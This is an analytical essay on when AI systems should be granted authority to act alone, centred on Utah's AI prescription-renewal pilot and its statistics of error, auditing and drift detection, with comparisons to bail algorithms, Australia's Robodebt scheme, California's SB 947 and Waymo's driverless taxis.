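Suppose a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* cases in a row contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is small, this chance falls to 5% when

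*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* cases without a serious error, researchers can therefore exclude, with 95% confidence, error rates above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
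| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit. But a system that makes a serious error in one case in 500 has a 61% chance of completing 250 cases without one. A single serious error would raise the number of cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

The rule also depends on reviewers noticing every serious error. If they notice only 40%, as in the earlier invented example, the limit after 250 cases in which they found none is 3/(0.4 × 250), or 3%.

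The 250 patients don't all take the same drug. If five of them take the blood thinner apixaban and all five renewals are sound, the result is compatible with a rate of serious errors as high as 45% for apixaban. This figure comes from the exact formula because the approximation fails for so few cases. The state could let software act alone on antihistamines after 250 patients and keep reviewing blood thinner renewals until it had checked enough of them.

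Still, 250 is a defensible number for Doctronic's first step, because doctors will check each of the next 1,000 patients' renewals soon after it goes out. But 250 clean cases would not be enough to justify ending the checks. Even after 1,250 clean cases, the serious error rate could plausibly be about one in 420. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often doctors make serious errors when they renew prescriptions. Utah could measure this by having the same reviewers check a random sample of ordinary renewals.

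Other pilots in Utah do have pass marks. Doctors must agree with Legion's system, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The system must refer patients who show signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

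According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla Health's app, which prescribes acne treatments, needs 95% agreement and must miss no "hard stops", cases in which the patient shouldn't get the drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors review prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. That group may include too few hard stops to show how often the app misses them. If ten of the patients have a hard stop and the app catches all ten, it could still be missing up to a quarter of such cases overall.

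### The results so far

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It didn't yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

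Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When she instead wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate.

The method behind the 97% figure favors the software. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so his review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. These physicians also judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If the software had failed to ask about a recent kidney problem, they would probably not have known about it.

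The software referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the referrals they assessed on clinical grounds. Erring on the side of caution is safer at this stage, but a patient may miss doses while waiting for a doctor she doesn't need.

Doctronic told reporters in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The pilot has therefore produced evidence only about how the software performs under supervision.

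### Objections from doctors and lawyers

The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after its launch, and 11 of the board's 14 members asked in April for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works, and that patients who renew without assessment may stay on poor treatment for years. State officials refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good reason not to stop Phase One, but it didn't answer the board's objection to the later phases.

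The state did change the pilot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) removing flecainide, asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal, and requiring a doctor's visit at about 90 days for some drugs. It also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", although the company had malpractice insurance. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the medical board, officials said they had removed one drug from the list, but HealthDay reported that they had removed two.

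In the memo, the office also considered whether the software needs access to patients' medical records. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not her blood pressure, kidney function or last hospital stay. The office admitted that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommended encouraging access to records rather than requiring it. One reason was that pharmacists, telehealth doctors and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without full records too. Another was that the list supposedly left out drugs that need regular laboratory tests. The second reason is weak, because in the same memo the office proposed laboratory tests for patients on chlorthalidone and blood thinners, and said kidney tests are relevant to metformin, which is also on the list.

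The legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh criticised the pilot in the New England Journal of Medicine. A state can't waive federal law, Gerke explains in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. If the software is a medical device, the FDA would normally have to authorise it, even for a pilot. Federal law also requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a refill, which she takes to mean a human. Doctronic could reply that each renewal names a licensed clinician, but that would be unconvincing if the clinician never saw the case. The company's executives regard the service as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Gerke knew of no FDA enforcement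 action, so the legal question remains open.

Gerke, Cohen and Parikh also doubt that the pilot will do as much good as its supporters hope. The state's memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, but easier renewals can't help people who stop because of cost, side effects or a complicated regimen. This is a reason to expect less benefit, but it doesn't show that the renewals are unsafe. Gerke's clinical objection, that people's health changes and a clinician might notice a change that the software doesn't, is more directly about safety.

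The three also warned that renewals could lead to AI writing first prescriptions. Nolla began doing that in Utah on 5 October 2026, for eight topical acne treatments. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved it, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Utah approved two other pilots at the same time, in which August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the programme.

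### Finding errors that nobody reports

When a system starts to act alone, clinicians no longer check each case, and the hospital loses its best source of information about errors. A doctor still looks at the cases the system refers, but those are the difficult ones and reveal little about the rest. The hospital may learn about errors in the other cases late or never. For example, a patient who bleeds because of a drug she should have stopped may go to another hospital, where nobody has heard of the software.

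Complaints don't fill the gap, because patients rarely know when the software has missed something.

A hospital can audit a random sample of cases, so that the audited cases resemble the ones nobody reviews. It then investigates each one thoroughly, for instance by phoning the patient and obtaining her laboratory results. Rereading the software's notes alone would miss any information it failed to collect.

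The hospital can audit risky cases more often if it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In a hypothetical example, a service renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, 500 of them for blood thinners, and the hospital audits 20% of the blood thinner renewals and 2% of the others. Each error it finds among the blood thinners then represents five, and each error among the others represents 50. If it finds two errors among the blood thinners and one among the others, it should estimate 60 errors in all (2 × 5 + 1 × 50), or 0.6% of renewals. The estimate is rough because 50 of the 60 errors are extrapolated from a single case.

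A small service needs to audit a large share of its cases. Under Doctronic's agreement, reviewers could check only 50 of 1,000 renewals in a month. If one renewal in 500 contained a serious error, they would find an error about every ten months, by which time about 20 would have occurred. A minimum number of reviews would work better than a percentage.

The audit should also detect *drift*, a change in a system's performance after approval caused by changes in patients, equipment or the model. Reacting to every bad month would cause many false alarms, but waiting for an annual report could leave patients exposed to a failing system for too long. A *sequential test* addresses both problems by updating a running score after each audited case. In a version that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, the score never falls below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline.

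Suppose the hospital accepts an error rate of 1% and wants an alarm if the rate reaches 3%. The test changes the score as follows:

- for an error, it adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10;
- for a correct decision, it adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.02.

If the alarm sounds at a score of 3, three errors in quick succession will trigger it, as will four within about 70 cases. When the true error rate is 1%, there will be a false alarm about once in 2,800 audited cases. If the rate jumps to 3%, the alarm will sound after about 190 audited cases on average. At 50 audits a month, that takes nearly four months, during which a system deciding 1,000 cases a month would make about 114 errors. At 200 audits a month, it would make about 28 errors before the alarm. The hospital can choose how much harm to risk by deciding how many cases to audit.

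### When the model changes

Evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next. Adam Oskowitz, who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that reviewers have found it too cautious. Patients might benefit, but the new approvals would be borderline cases that the earlier version referred, and the 97% agreement rate does not cover those.

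A company doesn't always have to start again. A new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the two give different answers, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases in which only the new version is wrong

Suppose a company runs the old and new versions of an AI system on 10,000 old retinal photographs, and the two versions disagree on 150. Doctors can check those 150 instead of all 10,000. If the new version is wrong on five of them, it adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the error rate across all 10,000. This doesn't work nearly as well for a chatbot, because a new version may ask different questions, and the old transcripts don't contain patients' answers to them.

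A clinic may not know that the model has changed, because the company that sells the medical product often rents the underlying language model from another company. The clinic's contract should require notice of any change and continued access to the old version until the new one has passed its tests. Mesko (2026) also argues in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* that continuous monitoring matters most when underlying models are updated. Doctronic's agreement allows the company to keep improving the system, including by training it on clinical outcomes, but doesn't require a new version to repeat any phase.

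A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer change a medical device without a new submission to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI.

For example, a plan for retinal software might allow a new camera if sensitivity on 1,000 new photographs of diseased eyes stays above a stated level. This is a sensible way to let products improve, because the manufacturer has to commit to the test before seeing the result. But the manufacturer usually runs the test itself, and a plan covers only changes that someone foresaw. It would be difficult to write a plan for replacing a chatbot's language model with a future model whose weaknesses nobody knows yet.

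### Who should grant the authority

In Utah, an AI office and a licensing agency decide together, and the medical board only advises them. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license AI companies as healthcare providers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a critical essay by a physician, describes the September version of the institute's model bill. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

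Under the bill, a company would first get a provisional licence for two years. It would get a full licence if its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company would get it automatically, based on its own sworn statement.

A deadline protects companies from officials who never answer, but if missing it grants the license automatically, an understaffed agency could license a system without examining it. The bill could instead require the agency to explain a delay, or let the company start using the system under supervision while it waits. The bill's performance standard, "reasonably prudent," is also low and vague. It resembles the standard of care in negligence law, so a system could meet it and still do worse than most doctors.

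The bill also makes authority easier to grant than to limit. Two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor would have to approve any rule that substantially restricted what an AI provider may do, and no other licensing board could restrict reliance on the service. In a staged system, authority needs to be easier to limit than to grant, because regulators have to be able to act on early signs of harm.

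Under the AMA's October framework, providers would ask what function a system performs, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. Kallur notes that providers should keep revisiting the questions about evidence and oversight. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic limits it to permission for a system to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". Such permission suits staged authority better than the Cicero bill does, because a hospital can withdraw it for one function and keep the rest. However, the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much evidence is enough.

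On 12 November, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards published a report from a joint forum. It sets priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce, according to the release *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, posted by cfelixcpa (2026). State boards have long investigated complaints against doctors but have far less experience of auditing software.

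Through a programme called ADVOCATE, the federal health research agency ARPA-H is funding teams to build AI agents for people with heart disease and obtain FDA authorisation in about three years, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Healthcare Agencies Prepare for Agentic AI*. The agents would help manage medicines and symptoms between visits, and would refer patients who reach set thresholds to clinicians. One agent would deal with patients and another would supervise it.

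A supervising agent could check every case, which no hospital can afford to have doctors do. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the agent it supervises. Suppose the first agent makes a serious error in one case in 200. If the supervisor catches 90% of these errors, one case in 2,000 would still have an undetected error. But if it misses half of the errors because it has the same blind spots, and catches 90% of the rest, the figure would be about one in 360. The hospital would still need people to audit both agents.

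Utah officials have suggested to the state's medical board that the FDA could evaluate an AI system's training and the state could then monitor the system through a "digital residency". This division of work seems the most promising, because the FDA is better placed to test a product once for the whole country, while a state can see how local clinics use it. Each should be able to suspend the system without waiting for the other.

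### Taking the authority back

Utah can end Doctronic's pilot with a single notice. Ending it is easy while doctors review every case, but would be much harder if clinics had come to depend on the software.

Suppose a clinic network receives 10,000 renewal requests a month and the software handles 7,200 of them without a doctor, the same share it recommended for renewal in Utah. If a doctor needs three minutes for each request, replacing the software would take 360 hours a month, or between two and three full-time doctors. If the network has dismissed those doctors, withdrawing the software could leave thousands of people without their medicines. A regulator who knows this may hesitate to act on a warning.

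The network could have doctors keep deciding a random tenth of those requests without the software. This would take 36 hours a month, keep them in practice and show how often they make errors with the same kind of patient. But they could not suddenly do ten times as much work, so the network would also need a contract with outside doctors. Those doctors might not be available if every clinic in the state used the same software and lost it on the same day. A regulator should therefore total the reserve doctors across the state, counting each one only once.

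When an AI's authority is withdrawn, some tasks allow more time than others for people to take over. Utah's pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without a doctor's approval, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. Doctors could handle blood thinners first and have about a month for many of the other medicines. A retinal screening programme could postpone appointments for a few weeks. A hospital that relied on software to read X-rays at night would need a radiologist that evening.

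The regulator often won't have to withdraw all of the system's authority. It can remove one drug, as Utah did, restore the previous version of the model, or return the system to supervised action. But supervised action requires staff. Reviewing the 7,200 monthly renewals at one minute each would take 120 hours.

The network also has to find patients whom the system has already harmed. If an alarm takes four months to go off, staff may need to review nearly 29,000 renewals. They can narrow the search if they know which version of the system decided each case and what information it used. Doctronic's agreement requires a log of every decision. But it exempts the software from the usual duty to make medical records available to patients, so a patient's next doctor may not learn that software renewed her drug.

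A regulator should ask to see these arrangements before a system starts to act alone. The clinic could test them by switching the software off for a day each year and counting how many patients its staff can still serve.

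## How the answer changes in courts, public benefits, employment and driving

Driverless taxis steer and brake without anyone's approval, although a mistake can kill. From July 2027, a Californian employer that relies mainly on software to discipline an employee will need a person to corroborate the decision, although the employee may lose no more than a day's pay. The seriousness of an error evidently doesn't determine by itself who gets the final decision. Four other questions help to explain the difference:

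- Can anyone observe the right answer?
- Does the decision itself determine what data exist?
- Is the state using its power over the person?
- Can an error be undone?

### Courts: nobody sees what detained people would have done

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until trial on a promise to return, must pay cash bail, or must stay in jail. The judge has to predict whether the defendant will miss court and, in most states, whether he will commit another crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to predict this from the records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so the researchers used failure to appear as their main measure of "crime".

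In their simulations, if the city had released defendants according to the model's predictions, it could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

The researchers could observe those failures because the judges had released the defendants, but they could not observe what the jailed defendants would have done. In an invented example, a model would free 100 people whom judges jailed and jail 100 whom they released. Of the 100 released by the judges, 45 failed to appear. The model predicts that only 15 of the 100 jailed by the judges would have done so, so the swap seems to prevent 30 failures. But the judges may have jailed those people for good reasons that the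 records don't contain, such as a threat to leave the country. If 45 of them would also have failed to appear, the swap would not reduce the number of failures.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers can let the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, since they know what happened to everyone in both groups. This comparison can show that the model is better than the strict judge at choosing the additional defendants to jail, but it can't show what would happen if the model freed people whom even lenient judges jail. The largest simulated gains depend on assumptions about those people.

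A hospital can check for missed diagnoses by re-examining a random sample of the patients its software clears. The equivalent check in court would mean randomly releasing some of the defendants the court considers dangerous, which it can hardly do.

### What judges did with a risk score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge received the PSA and the recommendation in even-numbered cases and decided without them in odd-numbered ones.

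The first analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge released defendants without requiring a deposit in 705 of the 943 cases decided without the score (about 75%) and 705 of the 948 decided with it (about 74%). The score had little effect overall, though it may have led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for some men.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same interim data to test whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. She disagreed with the score's recommendation in 24% of cases when she saw it and 30% when she didn't, but her error rate did not improve significantly. The researchers also estimated that making the recommendation final would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it, especially non-white defendants. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also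 have given worse results.

As in screening, the choice between the judge and the score depends on how bad each error is. For new violent crime, the evidence favoured the judge if needless cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit such a crime. Below that threshold, the evidence was inconclusive. The score alone was not clearly better under any weighting of the two errors that the researchers tried.

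The New York simulations used different algorithms, so these results don't contradict them. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), found that most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods instead of machine learning. Across validation studies of six pretrial tools, the usual measure of performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A score of 0.70 means that, given one defendant who will fail to appear and one who won't, the tool ranks the first as riskier 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same review found that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

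In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The Dane County judge may have been unusually good, or the PSA unusually easy to beat. Either way, a court has to measure its own judges to know whether they improve on an algorithm, as a hospital has to measure its reviewers.

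### Why a better forecast does not settle whether to detain

A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge releases him without bail, but not how bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court. The first is careless about dates, and having money at stake would reduce his risk to 10%. The second has no way to get to the courthouse, so bail would leave his risk at 30%. They have the same score, but the case for imposing bail is much stronger for the first.

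*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four groups for this reason. Some would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would reoffend either way. Bail would stop a third group from reoffending but cause a fourth group to reoffend, which could happen if a defendant who couldn't pay lost his job while in jail. A judge would like to impose bail only on the third group, but nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because his behavior can't be seen both with and without bail.

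The researchers applied this idea to a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in Utah. The judges there were harsher than the tool. When they did not see its recommendation, they imposed cash bail where the tool would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases. When they saw the recommendation, the figure fell to 46.1%. Whether this was an improvement depended on how much harm the researchers assigned to bail itself, to a new crime and to detaining someone needlessly. When they treated bail as more harmful, the evidence more often favoured giving judges the score.

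Even a perfectly calibrated forecast does not settle this choice. If a court jails 100 people who each have a 30% chance of committing a crime, it stops at most 30 who would have committed one and jails at least 70 who would not have. None of the 100 has been convicted of the current charge. A legislature could help decide whether that is acceptable by setting a risk threshold, but a person the state wants to jail also has a strong claim to answer the case against him.

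A human judge doesn't guarantee him that chance. The Utah judges made their first decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. If the point of requiring a human is to let people contest their detention, the law also needs to require a hearing.

A court might reasonably let software release people but not jail them. The court would then see what every person released by the software went on to do, and no innocent person would lose his liberty because of a score. The policy would still need a limit on risk, because a released defendant could commit a crime whose harm can't be undone.

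### Robodebt: an unlawful rule applied to hundreds of thousands of people

Australia's Robodebt scheme used very simple software. From 2016, the government's online system compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight.

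This works for people with steady earnings. But suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then nothing from January to June, when she receives benefits. The system counts this as A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it calculates that the government overpaid her by A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$6,500 even though she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

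Officials had checked about 20,000 such cases a year before the online system, which sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to repay the money and add A$112 million in compensation. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

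An official with enough time and the power to obtain payslips would have stopped many of these debts, because she would have seen that the student earned nothing while on benefits. Payslips and bank records usually show whether such a debt is correct, so the government could also have checked a few hundred calculated debts before launch and found out how often averaging was wrong.

But an official instructed to average the income would have produced the same bill. Staff had calculated some debts this way in 2015, before the online system started. The rule was at fault, because the law based benefits on fortnightly income and an average doesn't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. Requiring a signature on every debt might have slowed the scheme but would not have made it lawful.

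Human review after the decision also failed to stop it. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not establish a debt. The department didn't appeal his decisions, although an appeal could have led to a public ruling, and it continued to use averaging for other people. His decisions helped the people who had appealed, but many others paid because they no longer had their old payslips or assumed that the government must be right. It would have been a mistake to count their payments as proof that the debts were accurate, because the department's own demands had produced them.

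The GDPR's right to human intervention would have a similar weakness if people had to ask for it case by case. Robodebt needed a duty to publish the first adverse rulings, and someone who could suspend the whole scheme after them.

Refunds could reverse only part of the harm. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. A benefits agency can reduce this danger by letting software approve claims but requiring officials to prove debts and justify refusals. California has a similar rule for health insurers.

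### Dismissal: what counts as the right answer?

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, the same day as the clinical law AB 1979. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system when it disciplines or dismisses an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer cannot use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

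The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. If the state shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the output. The penalty is $500 per violation, and the labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

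The law is narrower than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, which he called "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new law covers only employees, so it probably won't help a delivery driver who works as a contractor and loses access to an app. It also exempts some aerospace and defence work, and unions can waive it in a collective agreement that provides other protection from management by algorithm.

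PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* says that a manager must support the software's decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. The statute is weaker, because it lets the manager use the same data as the software. She may therefore notice that the software misread the data, but may not notice that the data are misleading.

For example, suppose one employee completes ten tasks a month but takes three months of medical leave, while another completes eight a month all year. Software that ranks employees by annual output will select the first for dismissal, even though she completes more in each month she works. A manager who checks the totals will confirm that hers is lower, at 90 tasks to 96. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports a similar complaint from Meta employees, who said that biased AI tools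 disproportionately selected for layoffs people who had taken medical leave. SB 947 separately forbids employers to use a system in ways that violate employment or civil rights law, so human corroboration would not excuse illegal discrimination.

Accuracy has a clear meaning when an employer accuses someone of a specific act, such as falsifying expenses. Suppose 1% of 10,000 employees do this, and software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 90 guilty people and 495 innocent ones, so only about 15% of those flagged will be guilty. A human investigator adds a lot here because she can obtain facts that the software lacks. She could clear most of the 495 by asking for receipts and hearing the employees' explanations.

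Accuracy is harder to define if the software predicts who will perform badly. The usual records of performance are supervisors' ratings and output figures, so a model that predicts them accurately may be repeating a supervisor's prejudice. The employer also never sees how dismissed employees would have performed. It could find out by keeping a random half of the people flagged for dismissal, which would be much easier to justify than releasing dangerous defendants at random. Even then, the employer would have to decide how poor someone's work must be to warrant dismissal.

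Requiring a human decision protects employees less in California than it might elsewhere, because employers there can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason. SB 947 restricts how employers use software, but it doesn't require a manager who acts on her own judgment to be fair.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several American cities without a driver. Remote staff can offer guidance when a car's software can't resolve a situation, but they don't approve each turn or stop, and nobody could approve an emergency stop in time. Society has allowed machines to make these decisions even though a mistake can kill passengers, pedestrians or drivers of other cars.

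Crashes are easier to count than most medical errors. Police, insurers and injured people usually find out about serious crashes immediately, and since 2021 American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Researchers can learn whether an automated taxi crashed regardless of what its software decided. They can then divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers.

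Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published such a comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with the human benchmark, the taxis had about 80% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 85% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure is less precise because such crashes are rare. Waymo's figures for 127 million miles up to September 2025 were similar.

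It is too early to tell from these numbers whether self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two in 127 million miles. Using the same reasoning as the rule of three, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human rate.

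The choice of benchmark matters as much here as it does in medicine. Waymo's researchers compared its taxis with human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, and adjusted for injuries that nobody had reported to the police. But the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a new driverless car should be compared with a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. To use invented numbers, if average drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, careful drivers 2.5 and the taxis 0.8, the taxis would have 80% fewer crashes than average drivers and 68% fewer than careful ones. If the taxis had three crashes per million miles, they would be safer than the average driver but not the careful one.

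A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this criticism. Over 25.3 million miles, the taxis led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety equipment. The study didn't separate out careful drivers. Waymo also took part in both studies, so independent researchers should repeat the comparisons. The results apply only to the roads and weather in which the taxis drove.

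Koopman also objects to judging safety by averages alone, because a company could reduce total crashes while its cars did something that no competent driver should do. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall. No child was hurt, but one software fault had caused the same dangerous behaviour across a whole fleet.

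Regulators can also take a fleet off the road quickly. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. Passengers could take other taxis, so the state didn't face the problem a clinic network would have if it had to stop using its AI after dismissing its doctors.

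### The four features side by side

Driving shows that people will let machines make irreversible decisions if they can count the errors and compare them with a human standard. Decisions about dismissal and bail are harder to delegate, partly because employers and courts can't observe what would have happened if they had decided differently. When the state uses its power, its decisions must be lawful as well as accurate. Even if Robodebt had calculated most debts correctly, the government would still have needed a legal basis for each one.

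| Decision | Can anyone observe the right answer? | Does the decision determine the data? | Is the state using its power? | Can an error be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Often, through later tests or the course of the illness | Partly: cleared patients may get no further tests | Rarely | Often, if someone finds it in time |
| Treatment choice | Only partly, because it depends on the patient's values | Yes, but randomised trials can compare groups | Rarely | Sometimes: a patient can stop a drug but can't reverse most operations |
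| Bail | Only in part, and only for people the court releases | Yes: detention hides what the person would have done | Yes | No: a court can't give back time in jail or undo a new crime |
| Benefits | Usually, from payslips and other records | A little: people who pay without objecting make false debts look real | Yes | Partly: refunds return the money but don't undo the distress |
| Dismissal | Often for misconduct, rarely for future performance | Yes for performance, because the employee leaves | Only if the employer is a public body | Partly, through reinstatement and back pay |
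| Driving | Yes for crashes, usually at once | Very little | No, though the state licenses the vehicles | No for deaths and many serious injuries |
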